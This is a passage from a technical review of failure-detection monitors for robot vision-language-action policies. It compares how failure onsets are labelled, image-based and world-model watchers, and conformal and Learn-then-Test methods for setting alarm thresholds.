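The lead is large for π0, small for π0-FAST and absent for OpenVLA. Ma and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA does worse because it produces no overlapping plans.

These labels also limit how early the warning can come, because they change from normal to failing at the onset. A monitor that reproduced them perfectly would raise its alarm no earlier than the onset. Ma and colleagues report that at the most accurate threshold, the average alarm came before the average onset. That is encouraging, but some alarms may still have come late, since one alarm ten seconds early and another eight seconds late average one second early.

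### Letting the monitor find the onset

Hide-and-Seek needs only whole-rollout labels but doesn't apply them to every step. It compares a failed rollout with a successful one and asks only that the highest score in the failed one exceed the highest in the successful one by a margin m:

loss₁ = max(0, m − max s(failed) + max s(successful))

If the highest score is 0.9 in the failed rollout and 0.3 in the successful one, and the margin is 1, the loss is 0.4. Training then raises the highest score in the failed rollout and lowers the highest score in the successful one. The pooling in INSIGHT relies on a similar idea.

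After 50 rounds of training, a second loss takes effect within each failed rollout. The method treats the sharpest rise in the score as the probable onset and pushes the average score after it above the average before it:

loss₂ = max(0, m′ − mean s(from the rise on) + mean s(before the rise))

For scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the sharpest rise is at the fourth step. The scores average 0.13 before that step and 0.80 from it onward. This gap is larger than a margin m′ of 0.5, so the loss is zero.

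When Park and colleagues trained on the onsets estimated by GPT-5.2 instead, balanced accuracy on new tasks hardly changed for OpenVLA (83.6% compared with 83.4%) and rose by about three points for π0. An engineer who has only success and failure labels may therefore lose little accuracy by training on estimated onsets, but still needs real onset labels to test the timing of the warnings.

On a real xArm 6 running π0.5, Hide-and-Seek reached 91.4% on a new cube task and 97.2% on a new kitchen task, compared with 79.7% and 87.8% for the summing SAFE probe. Each test used only 40 rollouts of one new task, so a few different outcomes would noticeably change these figures.

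In simulation, the monitor's alarms on new tasks came before the onset of failure by an average of 2% of the rollout for OpenVLA and 5% for π0. For OpenVLA that is half a second, which may be enough time to stop an arm but is hardly enough to consult a person. The average includes only the failures that the monitor caught.

### Training only on what comes before

Podolinsky and colleagues want the alarm to come before the onset, so they train their monitor, VLA-TuG, on the steps that lead up to it. A recurrent network reads the policy's activations, and separate outputs give a failure score and the likely type of failure. They tried four ways of labelling a failed rollout. Applied to the earlier timeline, with its onset at 10.4 seconds, the schemes look like this:

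| Scheme | 0 to 8 s | 8 to 10.4 s | After 10.4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-onset | failure | failure | left out |
| Onset | normal | failure | left out |
| Post-onset | normal | failure | failure |
| Whole rollout | failure | failure | failure |

To compare them, Podolinsky and colleagues use the area under the early-detection curve, up to a false alarm rate of 40%. After division by 0.4, this equals the average share of failures caught in time over that range of false alarm rates. Chance is not 50% on this scale. If alarms are equally likely in failed and successful rollouts and always come early enough, the early detection rate equals the false alarm rate f, and the score is:

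(1/0.4) ∫₀^0.4 f df = 0.4/2 = 20%

If only half of the alarms in failed rollouts came by the onset, the score would be 10%. A result below 20% can therefore mean that a monitor detects failures too late.

The tests with the most tasks use LIBERO-X, a harder variant of LIBERO, with NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 as the policy. They hold out individual tasks, new combinations of familiar elements, or an entire skill such as pressing buttons. The scores below are for the held-out tasks.

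| Scheme | New tasks | New combinations | New skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-onset | 40.2% | 47.0% | 39.0% |
| Onset | 39.9% | 36.6% | 25.5% |
| Post-onset | 31.3% | 25.0% | 17.0% |
| Whole rollout | 38.4% | 31.3% | 21.6% |

Pre-onset labelling does best even though it marks the normal opening steps as failures, which Ma and colleagues object to. The two schemes that label the opening as normal do worse. On this test, training on the steps after the onset appears to do more harm than marking the opening steps as failures. Podolinsky and colleagues explain that a monitor trained on those later steps learns to recognise attempts that have already failed rather than ones that are about to fail.

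The measure also favours this scheme because it counts any alarm before the onset, even one in the first control cycle. A monitor can therefore score well by recognising difficult situations from the opening image.

Again, labels explain only part of the difference. The recurrent SAFE probe also trains on whole-rollout labels and reads the same activations, but it scored 41.2% on new combinations and 30.1% on new skills, far above the last row of the table. Against that probe, VLA-TuG's advantage shrinks from about 16 and 17 points to 6 and 9.

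### How early VLA-TuG warns

The full comparison adds LIBERO-10 and a real Kinova arm with eight tasks, one of them held out at a time.

| Setting | VLA-TuG, seen tasks | VLA-TuG, unseen tasks | Best other monitor, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 75.1% | 47.9% | 40.2% |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 70.5% | 47.4% | 51.2% |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 67.9% | 40.2% | 42.3% |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 67.0% | 47.0% | 46.2% |
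| LIBERO-X, new skills | 67.8% | 39.0% | 30.1% |
| Real robot | 47.6% | 25.8% | 25.1% |

On tasks from its training data, VLA-TuG clearly anticipates many failures. On unseen simulated tasks, on average it catches between 39% and 48% of failures in time, about twice the chance level. On the real robot, its score for unseen tasks is 25.8%, less than six percentage points above chance, with a standard deviation of 11.6 points between splits. An operator therefore could not rely on it to warn of failures on a new real-world task.

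The LIBERO-10 scores also need caution because a monitor could earn them partly by recognising a blocked camera view, without detecting any mistake. The policies rarely failed on these tasks, so Podolinsky and colleagues blocked part of the camera's view in half of the 500 episodes per policy. With π0.5, 110 episodes failed. If all of these were in the blocked half, a monitor that only recognised a blocked view would flag every failure, along with 140 of the 390 successes, a false alarm rate of 36%. If it ranked the blocked episodes at random, it would score about 55%, which is higher than VLA-TuG's 47.9%. Some failures probably occurred with a clear view, so this calculation is a best case for such a monitor.

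### Naming the kind of failure

VLA-TuG also assigns each failure to one of ten types, such as a bad grasp, a wrong object or a lack of progress. Some types are much more common than others. On the real robot, 57% of failures were bad grasps, while on LIBERO-X the most common type was a wrong object, at 37%. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore merge rare types and average the accuracy over the remaining types, so that always naming the most common one gives no advantage.

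| Setting | First guess correct | Chance | Correct type among first three guesses | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-X, unseen tasks | 20–26% | 14% | 56–60% | 43% |
| Real robot, seen tasks | 54% | 20% | 88% | 60% |
| Real robot, unseen tasks | 22% | 20% | 70% | 60% |

These figures cover only the failures that triggered an alarm. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest that a robot could prepare for the riskiest of the three candidates. That seems reasonable for familiar tasks. On unseen real tasks, the first guess is no better than chance, and its accuracy drops to 12% when the monitor gets the true onset, so the robot would have little basis for choosing between a new grasp and a new placement.

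### Who decides when a failure begins

Labelling all these tests would have been expensive a few years ago. Podolinsky and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to identify the type of failure in each failed rollout and estimate when it happened. The model then reviewed a slowed clip around that time and selected a single frame. In a final pass, it described the robot's actions in three-second windows. This cost about one cent per failed episode and produced labels for 3,180 simulated episodes, which they have released, and 399 real ones. At that price, researchers can relabel whenever the policy changes, though this is useful only if the labels are right.

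Researchers define the onset of a failure differently. Suppose the gripper misses the mushroom at 8 seconds, tries again and knocks it off the table at 15 seconds. Ma and colleagues would place the onset at 8 seconds, the first clear deviation. Park and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to find the first irreversible mistake, which would be at 15 seconds. Podolinsky and colleagues look for the mistake responsible for the failure, or the moment when an operator would take over, which could be either time. An alarm at 12 seconds would be four seconds late by Ma and colleagues' definition but three seconds early by Park and colleagues'.

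Such differences affect which monitor looks best. Podolinsky and colleagues tested this by shifting every onset two seconds later. On LIBERO-X, VLA-TuG gained just over two points and kept its rank. On LIBERO-10 with π0.5, however, STAC rose from 36.4% to 53.2%, almost level with VLA-TuG at 55.4%. On the real robot, a shift of only one second put the recurrent SAFE probe ahead of VLA-TuG. Bad grasps there begin after 4.7 seconds on average, so an error of a second or two is large.

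Only Park and colleagues checked machine-labelled failure onsets against human judgement. Four machine learning researchers watched 76 failed rollouts and agreed with GPT-5.2 in 90.7% of their ratings. But the videos showed GPT-5.2's answer, and the raters could accept small deviations. People tend to agree with a plausible suggestion, so agreement would probably be lower if the raters had judged the onsets independently. The agreement rate also doesn't measure how many seconds off the labels typically are.

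Podolinsky and colleagues use Gemini's labels for both training and testing but report no human check of them. If Gemini consistently marked onsets a second late, alarms less than a second late would count as early, and the error would not show in the results. Ma and colleagues use human labels but don't report how well the annotators agreed. If two people independently marked the onset in the same hundred videos, their typical disagreement in seconds would show which timing differences between monitors are large enough to matter.

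## Having a second model watch the robot

The general-purpose models that marked failure onsets in recorded videos could also monitor a robot while it works. A vision-language model takes the camera images and outputs text on whether the attempt is going well. A world model predicts how the scene will change if the robot carries out its planned actions. Neither needs the policy's token probabilities or activations, so engineers can use either one with a policy whose internals they can't access.

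### Explaining failures in words

*AHA* (2024) describes an early vision-language model built to recognise and explain robot failures. Existing models did this poorly and recordings of failures were scarce, so the developers wrote a program, FailGen, to generate them. It takes a successful simulated demonstration and alters it in one of seven ways so that it fails, for example by leaving the gripper open. They fine-tuned the model on about 49,000 of these examples. AHA looks at still images from key moments of a sub-task, such as picking up a mushroom, and writes whether the sub-task succeeded and, if not, why. In *Guardian* (2025), Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues also alter successful attempts, but they introduce mistakes in the plan as well as in the movement.

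An explanation such as "the gripper closed before it reached the mushroom" tells an operator what to correct, which a failure score of 0.8 does not. But people have to write the explanations used in training, whereas a warehouse robot's logs record success or failure automatically. ARMOR, which Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning*, learns from many logged outcomes and a few written explanations. It adds a separate yes-or-no output to Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, and then works in rounds. In each round, the model receives the video together with its previous verdict and explanation, and produces new ones. It runs several such chains in parallel and gives each a score:

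C = H(verdict) + λ H(explanation)

H is the entropy, averaged over tokens for the explanation, and λ is a weight. ARMOR keeps the chain with the lowest C and stops when another round does not lower C. The table shows the share of correct verdicts.

| Model | RLBench, simulated | ManiSkill, simulated | Sparrow, warehouse | ARMBench, warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL without fine-tuning | 37.6% | 54.8% | 45.3% | 50.0% |
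| Claude 3.7 with three examples | 56.1% | 62.5% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Fine-tuned on explained attempts only, much like AHA | 64.0% | 78.8% | 52.3% | 64.0% |
| ARMOR | 91.7% | 99.0% | 73.3% | 72.5% |

The simulated results may be less impressive than they look. Another general model, LLaVA-NeXT, scored 50.0% on both warehouse datasets but 6.7% on RLBench and 1.0% on ManiSkill. Always answering "success" would produce these scores if half of the warehouse attempts, 93.3% of the RLBench attempts and 99.0% of the ManiSkill attempts were failures. In that case, always answering "failure" would beat ARMOR on RLBench and match it on ManiSkill. LLaVA-NeXT's low scores could also be due to unusable answers, and accuracy alone can't show which explanation is right. On the warehouse datasets, which are a safer guide, ARMOR gets about one verdict in four wrong. The general models in this comparison date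 from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may need less fine-tuning.

The rounds mainly improve the explanations. On RLBench, a simpler version that answered only once gave correct verdicts 89.7% of the time, two percentage points below the full system. A language model compared each version's explanations with reference answers and rated them from 0 to 1. The simpler version scored 0.46 and the full system scored 0.72. An engineer who only needs an alarm could probably skip the extra rounds.

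### What an outside watcher can see

Suppose someone asks for the mushroom and the robot neatly puts a carrot on the plate instead. In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) call this a semantic misalignment error, meaning that the robot does something sensible but not what it was asked to do. The robot's successive plans agree with one another, and its activations may resemble those of a successful attempt. But a vision-language model can compare the images with the instruction, which is useful because several VLA models tended to ignore the instruction altogether.

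However, a second model watching the robot can't detect that the policy is uncertain between two plans until the arm moves. It is also hard to tell from camera images how firmly the gripper is holding an object, and Qi and colleagues suggest adding force sensors for such cases.

A monitor that watches from outside also needs labelled failures. In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that uses only the instruction and the camera images. They trained it first on 25 hours of robot recordings without failure labels, then on 52 labelled attempts at four tasks. It identified the current phase of the task, such as picking or placing, with 93.1% accuracy, but its average precision for failures, which is close to the area under the precision-recall curve, was only 45.9%. With 100 labelled attempts, average precision rose to 72.0%. The monitor therefore needed far more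 examples to recognise failures than to recognise what the robot was doing.

### Predicting what the next actions will lead to

An object lying on the table is normal before a grasp but a sign of failure after the arm has lifted. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, therefore give their monitor the robot's planned actions as well as the images. It builds on V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model that predicts abstract image features instead of pixels. In each control cycle, Foresight performs three steps:

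1. An encoder f turns the last eight camera frames c into features, z = f(c).
2. A predictor g estimates the features that will follow if the robot executes the planned action chunk A, ẑ = g(z, A).
3. A small transformer D reads all the predictions so far and outputs a failure score, s_t = D(ẑ₁, …, ẑ_t).

Zhang and colleagues leave the encoder unchanged, train the predictor on recordings from the robot in question, and train the transformer on whole-rollout labels. They compare Foresight with several monitors that use the policy's activations. The table gives the AUROC, with the best of those monitors in the last column.

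| Setting | Foresight | Best monitor reading the policy's activations |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0-FAST | 89% | 91% |
| ManiSkill-Long, π0-FAST | 84% | 83% |
| BEHAVIOR-1K, π0.5 | 76% | 72% |
| Real ReactorX arm, ACT | 93% | 89% |
| Real ReactorX arm, π0.5 | 87% | 78% |
| Real ReactorX arm, SmolVLA | 79% | 82% |
| Real Franka arm, GR00T N1.5 | 89% | 88% |

Foresight leads in five of the seven settings, but by more than four points in only one, and its standard deviation between splits reaches ten points. The result on BEHAVIOR-1K is still notable because successful attempts at these household tasks average more than 8,500 steps, about 34 times as many as on LIBERO-10.

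Even a monitor like Foresight, which learns from images and does not read the policy's activations, has to learn how a particular policy behaves. When trained on attempts by π0.5, it reached an AUROC of 94% on attempts by ACT, a smaller policy. When trained on ACT and tested on π0.5, it reached only 56%, close to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because π0.5 sometimes recovers from mistakes, for example by picking up a banana after missing a toy lion and then going back for the lion. A monitor that has only seen ACT may mistake this detour for a failure.

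### Does a watcher notice only after the mistake?

A common objection to image-based watchers is that an image can show a missed grasp only after it has happened. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a 2026 survey, calls monitoring retrospective if it uses only past measurements and predictive if it also forecasts what the system will do. AHA and ARMOR are retrospective because they judge footage of actions the robot has already carried out.

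*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test of the objection because its monitor has both a detector and a predictor. The detector estimates the current risk from features of the current image. The predictor estimates what those features will be after the next planned actions, and the same scoring layer converts them into a future risk. The monitor raises an alarm if either risk crosses its threshold. The table shows how far into failed attempts the first alarm came on average, as a percentage of the attempt's duration, with missed failures counted as 100%.

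| Policy and benchmark | Summing SAFE probe | Current image | Predicted features | Either alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 64.1% | 45.0% | 40.6% | 32.6% |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 37.8% | 46.6% | 46.1% | 39.5% |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 60.5% | 35.6% | 34.2% | 30.6% |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 71.9% | 67.5% | 64.2% | 59.2% |

Looking ahead makes the average alarm only 0.5 to 4.4 percentage points earlier. For OpenVLA, where a failed attempt lasts 26 seconds, this is at most about a second. The detector that sees only the current image raises the alarm earlier than the SAFE probe in three of the four settings. The objection therefore doesn't hold for image-based watchers in general. Images can show a gripper drifting off course before it misses, and a fast detector can detect this.

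Liu and colleagues also combine timing and false alarms in one score:

score = ½ [average share of the attempt remaining at the alarm + share of successes without an alarm]

The first average covers failed attempts and counts a missed failure as zero. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, as does one that always raises an alarm at the start. The predictor scored 0.005 to 0.014 higher than the detector, and using both scored 0.012 to 0.030 higher than using the detector alone. An increase in false alarms does not by itself explain why the alarms came earlier, though lowering the detector's threshold might have achieved part of the same gain.

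The predictor uses the planned actions. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with actions from another attempt at the same task, its score for OpenVLA fell from 0.683 to 0.618. But the detector, which receives no actions, scored 0.671, so most of the useful information was in the image.

Pei, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FARM*, found something similar with a different world model. They trained a small probe on the model's internal predictions. It reached an AUROC of 85.7% on new attempts at familiar tasks, with all attempts at a task cut to equal length. Using the input to the model's predictor instead gave 83.1%, so the prediction added 2.6 points.

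This may be partly because the forecasts are short. Foresight and ReAP forecast only to the end of the current action chunk, and a chunk of 50 actions lasts one second at 50 commands a second. If a robot is going to knock over a glass in five seconds, a one-second forecast will not show it.

### What each query costs

Slow computation can delay a warning far more than the lack of a forecast does. The times below were measured on different graphics cards, so only the large differences are meaningful.

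| Monitor | Time per query | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent SAFE probe | 0.16 ms | Zhang and colleagues |
| FARM, once the world model has run | 0.23 ms | Pei and colleagues |
| ReAP, current image | 9.7 ms | Liu and colleagues |
| ReAP, predicted features, in addition to the policy | 14 ms | Liu and colleagues |
| Foresight | 184 ms | Zhang and colleagues |
| ARMOR's base model, one answer | 7.95 s | Qi and colleagues |
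| ARMOR after three further rounds | 10.95 s | Qi and colleagues |

Probes add little computation because the policy already computes the activations they read. FARM has the same advantage only on a robot that already runs its world model for another purpose. Foresight takes 184 milliseconds on an H200, a data-centre graphics card, which fits into a control cycle of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds but uses more than a third of it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that running such a model on the robot is difficult and may rule out tasks that need fast reactions.

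ARMOR takes eight to eleven seconds to return a verdict on eight A100 GPUs. If the gripper misses the mushroom and the arm keeps moving, the arm can execute 400 commands in that time. The video model that Sentinel adds to its consistency check is similarly slow. Vision-language models this slow are better suited to checking a finished sub-task or explaining why a faster monitor has stopped the arm.

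### How far to trust the watcher's confidence

The second model can also be confidently wrong. Chowdhury and Au (2026) tested six vision-language models on real robot trajectories in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Failure Detection in Robotic Manipulation*. They propose that the model should judge whether it can complete a task, and pause and hand over to a person if it can't. They conclude that well-calibrated models can be trusted to ask for help at the right time. A model that is 95% sure of a wrong answer will not hand over, so much depends on how well calibrated the model is.

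*FUSE* (Zhang and Carlone, 2026) cites evidence that vision-language models often state confidence that is higher or lower than their accuracy, and notes that a made-up answer can have a high token probability. Its method samples several answers, measures how much their meanings differ, and combines this with an estimate of how ambiguous the image and question are. This improved calibration on general questions about images, but a robot would have to wait for the extra answers.

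ARMOR's way of choosing an answer is vulnerable to the same problem. Suppose one chain assigns a 90% probability to the attempt having succeeded, and another assigns 70% to it having failed. The entropies of their verdicts are 0.33 and 0.61, so if their explanations are equally certain, ARMOR picks "success" even if the robot has dropped the mushroom. The only new evidence in each round is the model's own earlier answer. On 300 test cases, both its certainty and its accuracy rose over the rounds, so some of the added confidence was justified, but this doesn't show how often a verdict given with 90% confidence is correct.

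Monitors that read the policy can be overconfident too, as OpenVLA's token probabilities showed. A second model helps most when it makes different mistakes from the policy, but the two may make the same ones, because VLA models usually start out as vision-language models and both may use the same camera. If the robot's arm hides the mushroom, both models may wrongly infer that the gripper is holding it.

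## Setting the alarm threshold and what it guarantees

Every monitor outputs a score, and an engineer has to decide how high it may rise before the robot stops. Choosing this threshold by trying out values, as in the example with ten mushroom rollouts, does not guarantee how well the monitor will work on the next hundred attempts. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from past rollouts so that the false alarm rate on new ones has a known limit, whatever distribution the scores follow.

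### A threshold from 99 successful rollouts

The method needs rollouts that the monitor did not see in training. Researchers call them the calibration set, although they serve to set a threshold and not to make stated confidence match success rates. In the simplest version, which Podolinsky and colleagues call max-conformal, only successful rollouts count:

1. Note the highest failure score in each of n successful rollouts.
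2. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a tolerated false alarm rate a, and set the threshold at position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

With n = 99 and a = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. The threshold is the 90th-lowest score, and nine of the 99 rollouts score above it.

To see why this works, add one more successful rollout. If it comes from the same process as the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It causes a false alarm only if it takes one of the top ten places, and the probability of that is 10 in 100. In general:

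P(false alarm) = (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) ≤ a

With too few successful rollouts, the calculation gives no usable threshold. The mushroom example has six successes, with highest scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.70. For a = 0.1, k is 6.3 rounded up, or 7, but there is no seventh score, so only a monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy the limit. For a = 0.2, k is 6 and the threshold is 0.70. Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 successes for calculating the threshold in each run on their real robot, so they could not set a limit below about 7%.

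Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, emphasise that the guarantee holds for any score, but that a poor score makes the result useless. For example, a monitor that outputs random scores, with a conformal threshold set to interrupt 10% of successful attempts, would catch only 10% of failures.

The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures, because the procedure never uses a failed rollout. With the threshold at 0.70, the monitor in the mushroom example misses two of the four failures.

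An engineer can instead limit misses by ranking failed rollouts by score. With 99 failures, a threshold at the 10th-lowest score misses a new failure 10% of the time on average. INSIGHT's simple baselines used conformal prediction to limit misses in this way. A limit on misses can conflict with a limit on false alarms. In the mushroom example, no threshold keeps both rates to 20%, because missing at most 20% of failures requires a threshold no higher than 0.45, the lowest of the four failure scores, while limiting false alarms to 20% requires a threshold of at least 0.70.

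### A threshold that changes during the attempt

A fixed threshold suits a score that has the same meaning throughout an attempt. The score of the summing SAFE probe can only rise, so a threshold high enough for the end of a long attempt is far too high near the beginning. *SAFE* therefore uses functional conformal prediction, which produces a band that varies with time:

1. Split the successful calibration rollouts into two groups, A and B.
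2. From group A, compute the average score μ_t at each step t and a spread w_t, the largest distance from the average at that step among the less extreme rollouts.
3. For each rollout in group B, find its worst moment, D = max over t of (s_t − μ_t)/w_t.
4. Sort the values of D and take the one at the conformal position, q. The threshold at step t is μ_t + q·w_t.

Suppose successful attempts have an average score of 0.5 with a spread of 0.2 after two seconds, and an average of 3.0 with a spread of 1.0 after ten seconds. If q is 1.5, the threshold is 0.8 after two seconds and 4.5 after ten. A failing attempt that scores 1.2 after two seconds triggers the alarm then, but with a fixed threshold of 4.5 the attempt would continue for several more seconds.

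The guarantee is the same as before, because step 3 reduces each rollout to one number and the ranking argument applies to those numbers. The guarantee covers the whole rollout, which matters because small chances of a false alarm at each step add up. If a successful rollout had a 1% chance of crossing the threshold at each of 100 independent steps, 63% of successful rollouts would raise an alarm.

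The band has two drawbacks. Only group B determines q, so the ranking uses fewer rollouts. Comparing attempts step by step also assumes that they progress at a similar pace. Seligmann and colleagues use a constant threshold for VLA-FAIL because a time-varying one does not suit episodes of very different lengths, such as those in their Drawer task.

### Good on average, uncertain for one robot

The 10% limit is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. In practice, the engineer collects one set, uses it to set one threshold, and keeps that threshold for months. If that set happens to contain unusually calm rollouts, the threshold will be too low.

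*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the size of this effect. If the scores have no ties and a(n + 1) is a whole number, the true false alarm rate of a threshold from one calibration set follows a Beta distribution:

F ~ Beta(a(n + 1), (1 − a)(n + 1)), with standard deviation √(a(1 − a)/(n + 2))

For n = 99 and a = 0.1, the true false alarm rate has a standard deviation of three percentage points across calibration sets. The rate is between 5% and 17% for about 95% of calibration sets, and above 10% for 46%. With 1,000 successes, the standard deviation falls to just under one point. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) compares the same two sizes in a simulation and concludes that with 100 examples, the average guarantee no longer usefully indicates how a single calibrated model will perform.

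A higher threshold solves this problem, although the monitor then catches fewer failures. If the engineer takes the 94th of the 99 scores instead of the 90th, the true false alarm rate exceeds 10% for only 6% of calibration sets. The engineer can therefore be 94% confident that the 10% limit holds for their own robot.

### Bounding false alarms and early misses together

VLA-TuG, the monitor that Podolinsky and colleagues trained on the steps before each failure, uses a procedure with this stronger kind of guarantee and also sets a minimum for the early detection rate. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of a threshold as a series of statistical tests. Each test starts from the assumption that a threshold violates the user's requirements, and accepts the threshold only if the calibration data make that assumption implausible.

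Suppose the demands are a false alarm rate of at most a and an early detection rate of at least b. For each candidate threshold, Podolinsky and colleagues count the false alarms among n_s successes and the early misses (failures without an alarm by the onset) among n_f failures. They then compute how likely such low counts would be if the true rates were exactly at the limits:

p₁ = P(Binomial(n_s, a) ≤ false alarms observed)

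p₂ = P(Binomial(n_f, 1 − b) ≤ early misses observed)

The larger of the two is the threshold's p-value, so a threshold has to pass on both counts.

Testing many thresholds means that some bad ones will pass by luck. The simplest way to keep the chance of accepting any bad threshold below δ = 10% is to divide δ by the number of candidates. VLA-TuG has 181, which would leave less than 0.06% for each. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a less strict method, fixed-sequence testing. The engineer chooses the order in advance, tests the thresholds one at a time at the full 10%, and stops at the first that fails. With two requirements, the acceptable thresholds lie somewhere in the middle of the range, so VLA-TuG starts a sequence at each of 40 points along the range and tests each sequence at 10%/40 = 0.25%.

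VLA-TuG uses the accepted threshold with the highest early detection rate on the calibration data. There is at least a 90% chance that every accepted threshold meets both demands on new rollouts from the same process. If no threshold passes, the procedure returns no threshold, which is called abstaining.

These tests demand a large safety margin. For 99 successes and a 10% limit on false alarms, the rules compare as follows:

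| Rule | False alarms allowed among the 99 |
|---|---|
| Max-conformal, average guarantee | 9 |
| One sequence of tests at 10% | 5 |
| 40 starting points at 0.25% each | 2 |

The margin for misses is similar. The monitor has to catch 65 of 100 failures in the calibration set to be certified as catching at least 50% of failures in time.

An abstention can therefore mean that the monitor is poor or only that the calibration set is small. Podolinsky and colleagues reported no certified thresholds for the real robot because 12 to 14 successes were too few. Even a threshold with no false alarms among 14 successes fails the test for a 30% limit. They ran the analysis only on the simulated LIBERO-X tasks, where each calibration set had 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures.

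### What happened in 14 runs

The 14 runs differ in their random seed and in which tasks, combinations or skills the researchers held out. For each false alarm target, Podolinsky and colleagues looked for the highest early detection target that Learn-then-Test could certify together with it in at least half of the runs. The table shows how often each method met the false alarm target. The percentages for Learn-then-Test cover only certified runs.

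| False alarm target | Early detection target | Runs certified | Learn-then-Test, seen tasks | Learn-then-Test, unseen tasks | Max-conformal, seen tasks | Max-conformal, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 0 | n/a | n/a | 57% | 50% |
| 15% | 15% | 7 | 100% | 86% | 57% | 14% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 | 100% | 71% | 57% | 21% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 | 100% | 75% | 57% | 7% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 | 100% | 86% | 57% | 0% |
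| 40% | 55% | 10 | 100% | 60% | 64% | 0% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 | 100% | 40% | 71% | 0% |

For targets of 15% and above, Learn-then-Test abstained in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs. It met its early detection targets in every certified run on seen tasks and in 57% to 90% of certified runs on unseen tasks. The time-varying band met its false alarm target in 50% to 79% of runs on seen tasks. On unseen tasks, it met the strictest target in 36% of runs and the two loosest in none.

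Podolinsky and colleagues present the abstentions as an advantage, since a warning before deployment is better than a threshold that misses its target unnoticed. That is reasonable, but the number of abstentions depends on the targets they chose. They kept only early detection targets that passed in at least half of the runs, so the count could not exceed seven. An operator who required 65% early detection with at most 15% false alarms would presumably have seen far more. The calibration sets were so small that, with a 10% limit on false alarms, a threshold could cause at most one and still pass, so it is unsurprising that no run was certified at that limit.

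### Is the comparison fair?

On seen tasks, the comparison is consistent with conformal prediction working as intended. Its guarantee applies to the average over runs, so many single runs will still exceed the target. With about 80 successes for calibration and a similar number for testing, a max-conformal threshold that works as intended would meet its target in slightly more than half of the runs, which fits the observed 57% to 71%. The average false alarm rates also stayed close to their targets.

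| False alarm target | Learn-then-Test, seen | Learn-then-Test, unseen | Max-conformal, seen | Max-conformal, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | n/a | n/a | 9.3% | 15.6% |
| 15% | 5.3% | 9.8% | 14.2% | 25.8% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 15.5% | 19.2% | 37.2% |
| 30% | 15.2% | 24.5% | 28.6% | 56.9% |
| 50% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 46.1% | 79.2% |

Learn-then-Test meets its false alarm targets more often because it sets stricter thresholds, but it therefore catches fewer failures. At a 15% target, it caught 39% of failures in time on seen tasks, compared with 65% for max-conformal. The two methods catch similar shares of failures when their actual false alarm rates are similar. Learn-then-Test with a 20% target had a 10.4% false alarm rate and caught 58% of failures in time, while max-conformal with a 10% target had a 9.3% rate and caught 53%. An engineer could therefore get much of the benefit of Learn-then-Test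 by setting max-conformal's target below the false alarm rate actually needed.

Still, the comparison is useful to an operator with one robot and one calibration set, who wants to know whether this threshold will stay within its limit. Max-conformal gives little assurance of that. Learn-then-Test also bounds early misses, which neither conformal method does. But seven to ten certified runs are too few to confirm the 90% guarantee. If each run had exactly a 90% chance of success, all seven out of seven would succeed almost half the time.

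Run-to-run variation can't explain the results on unseen tasks. Max-conformal's average false alarm rate was 1.7 to 2 times as high as on seen tasks, and Learn-then-Test's was 1.5 to 1.9 times as high, so the change of tasks hurt both methods about equally. Learn-then-Test met its targets more often mainly because its rates on seen tasks were further below them. It still missed the 50% target, with an average rate of 59% on unseen tasks.

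### Why the guarantee fails where robots most need help

All of these guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that new rollouts arise in the same way as those in the calibration set. A new rollout is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking only if this assumption holds. If someone moves the camera or asks for a task the robot has never done, the monitor may rate successful attempts as unusual throughout, and their scores may rank in the top ten far more than 10% of the time.

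But the robot is most likely to fail, and the operator most needs a reliable alarm, when the camera position or task is unfamiliar. A rollout under such conditions can't be exchangeable with a calibration set that contains none of them. Podolinsky and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees for unseen tasks hold only empirically, if at all.

*SAFE* reports a similar result. In a test of the band with one random split, the share of successful attempts on unseen tasks that raised no alarm stayed close to the intended level for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10 and for the copy of π0 in SimplerEnv, but fell below it in the other three settings, including the real Franka arm. *SAFE* attributes the shortfall to differences between the calibration and test scores.

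The researchers also chose the probe's settings based on how well they performed on the same rollouts used for calibration. This weakens exchangeability even for familiar tasks, because the monitor may separate successes from failures better on these rollouts than on new ones. An engineer should keep the calibration rollouts out of every earlier decision.

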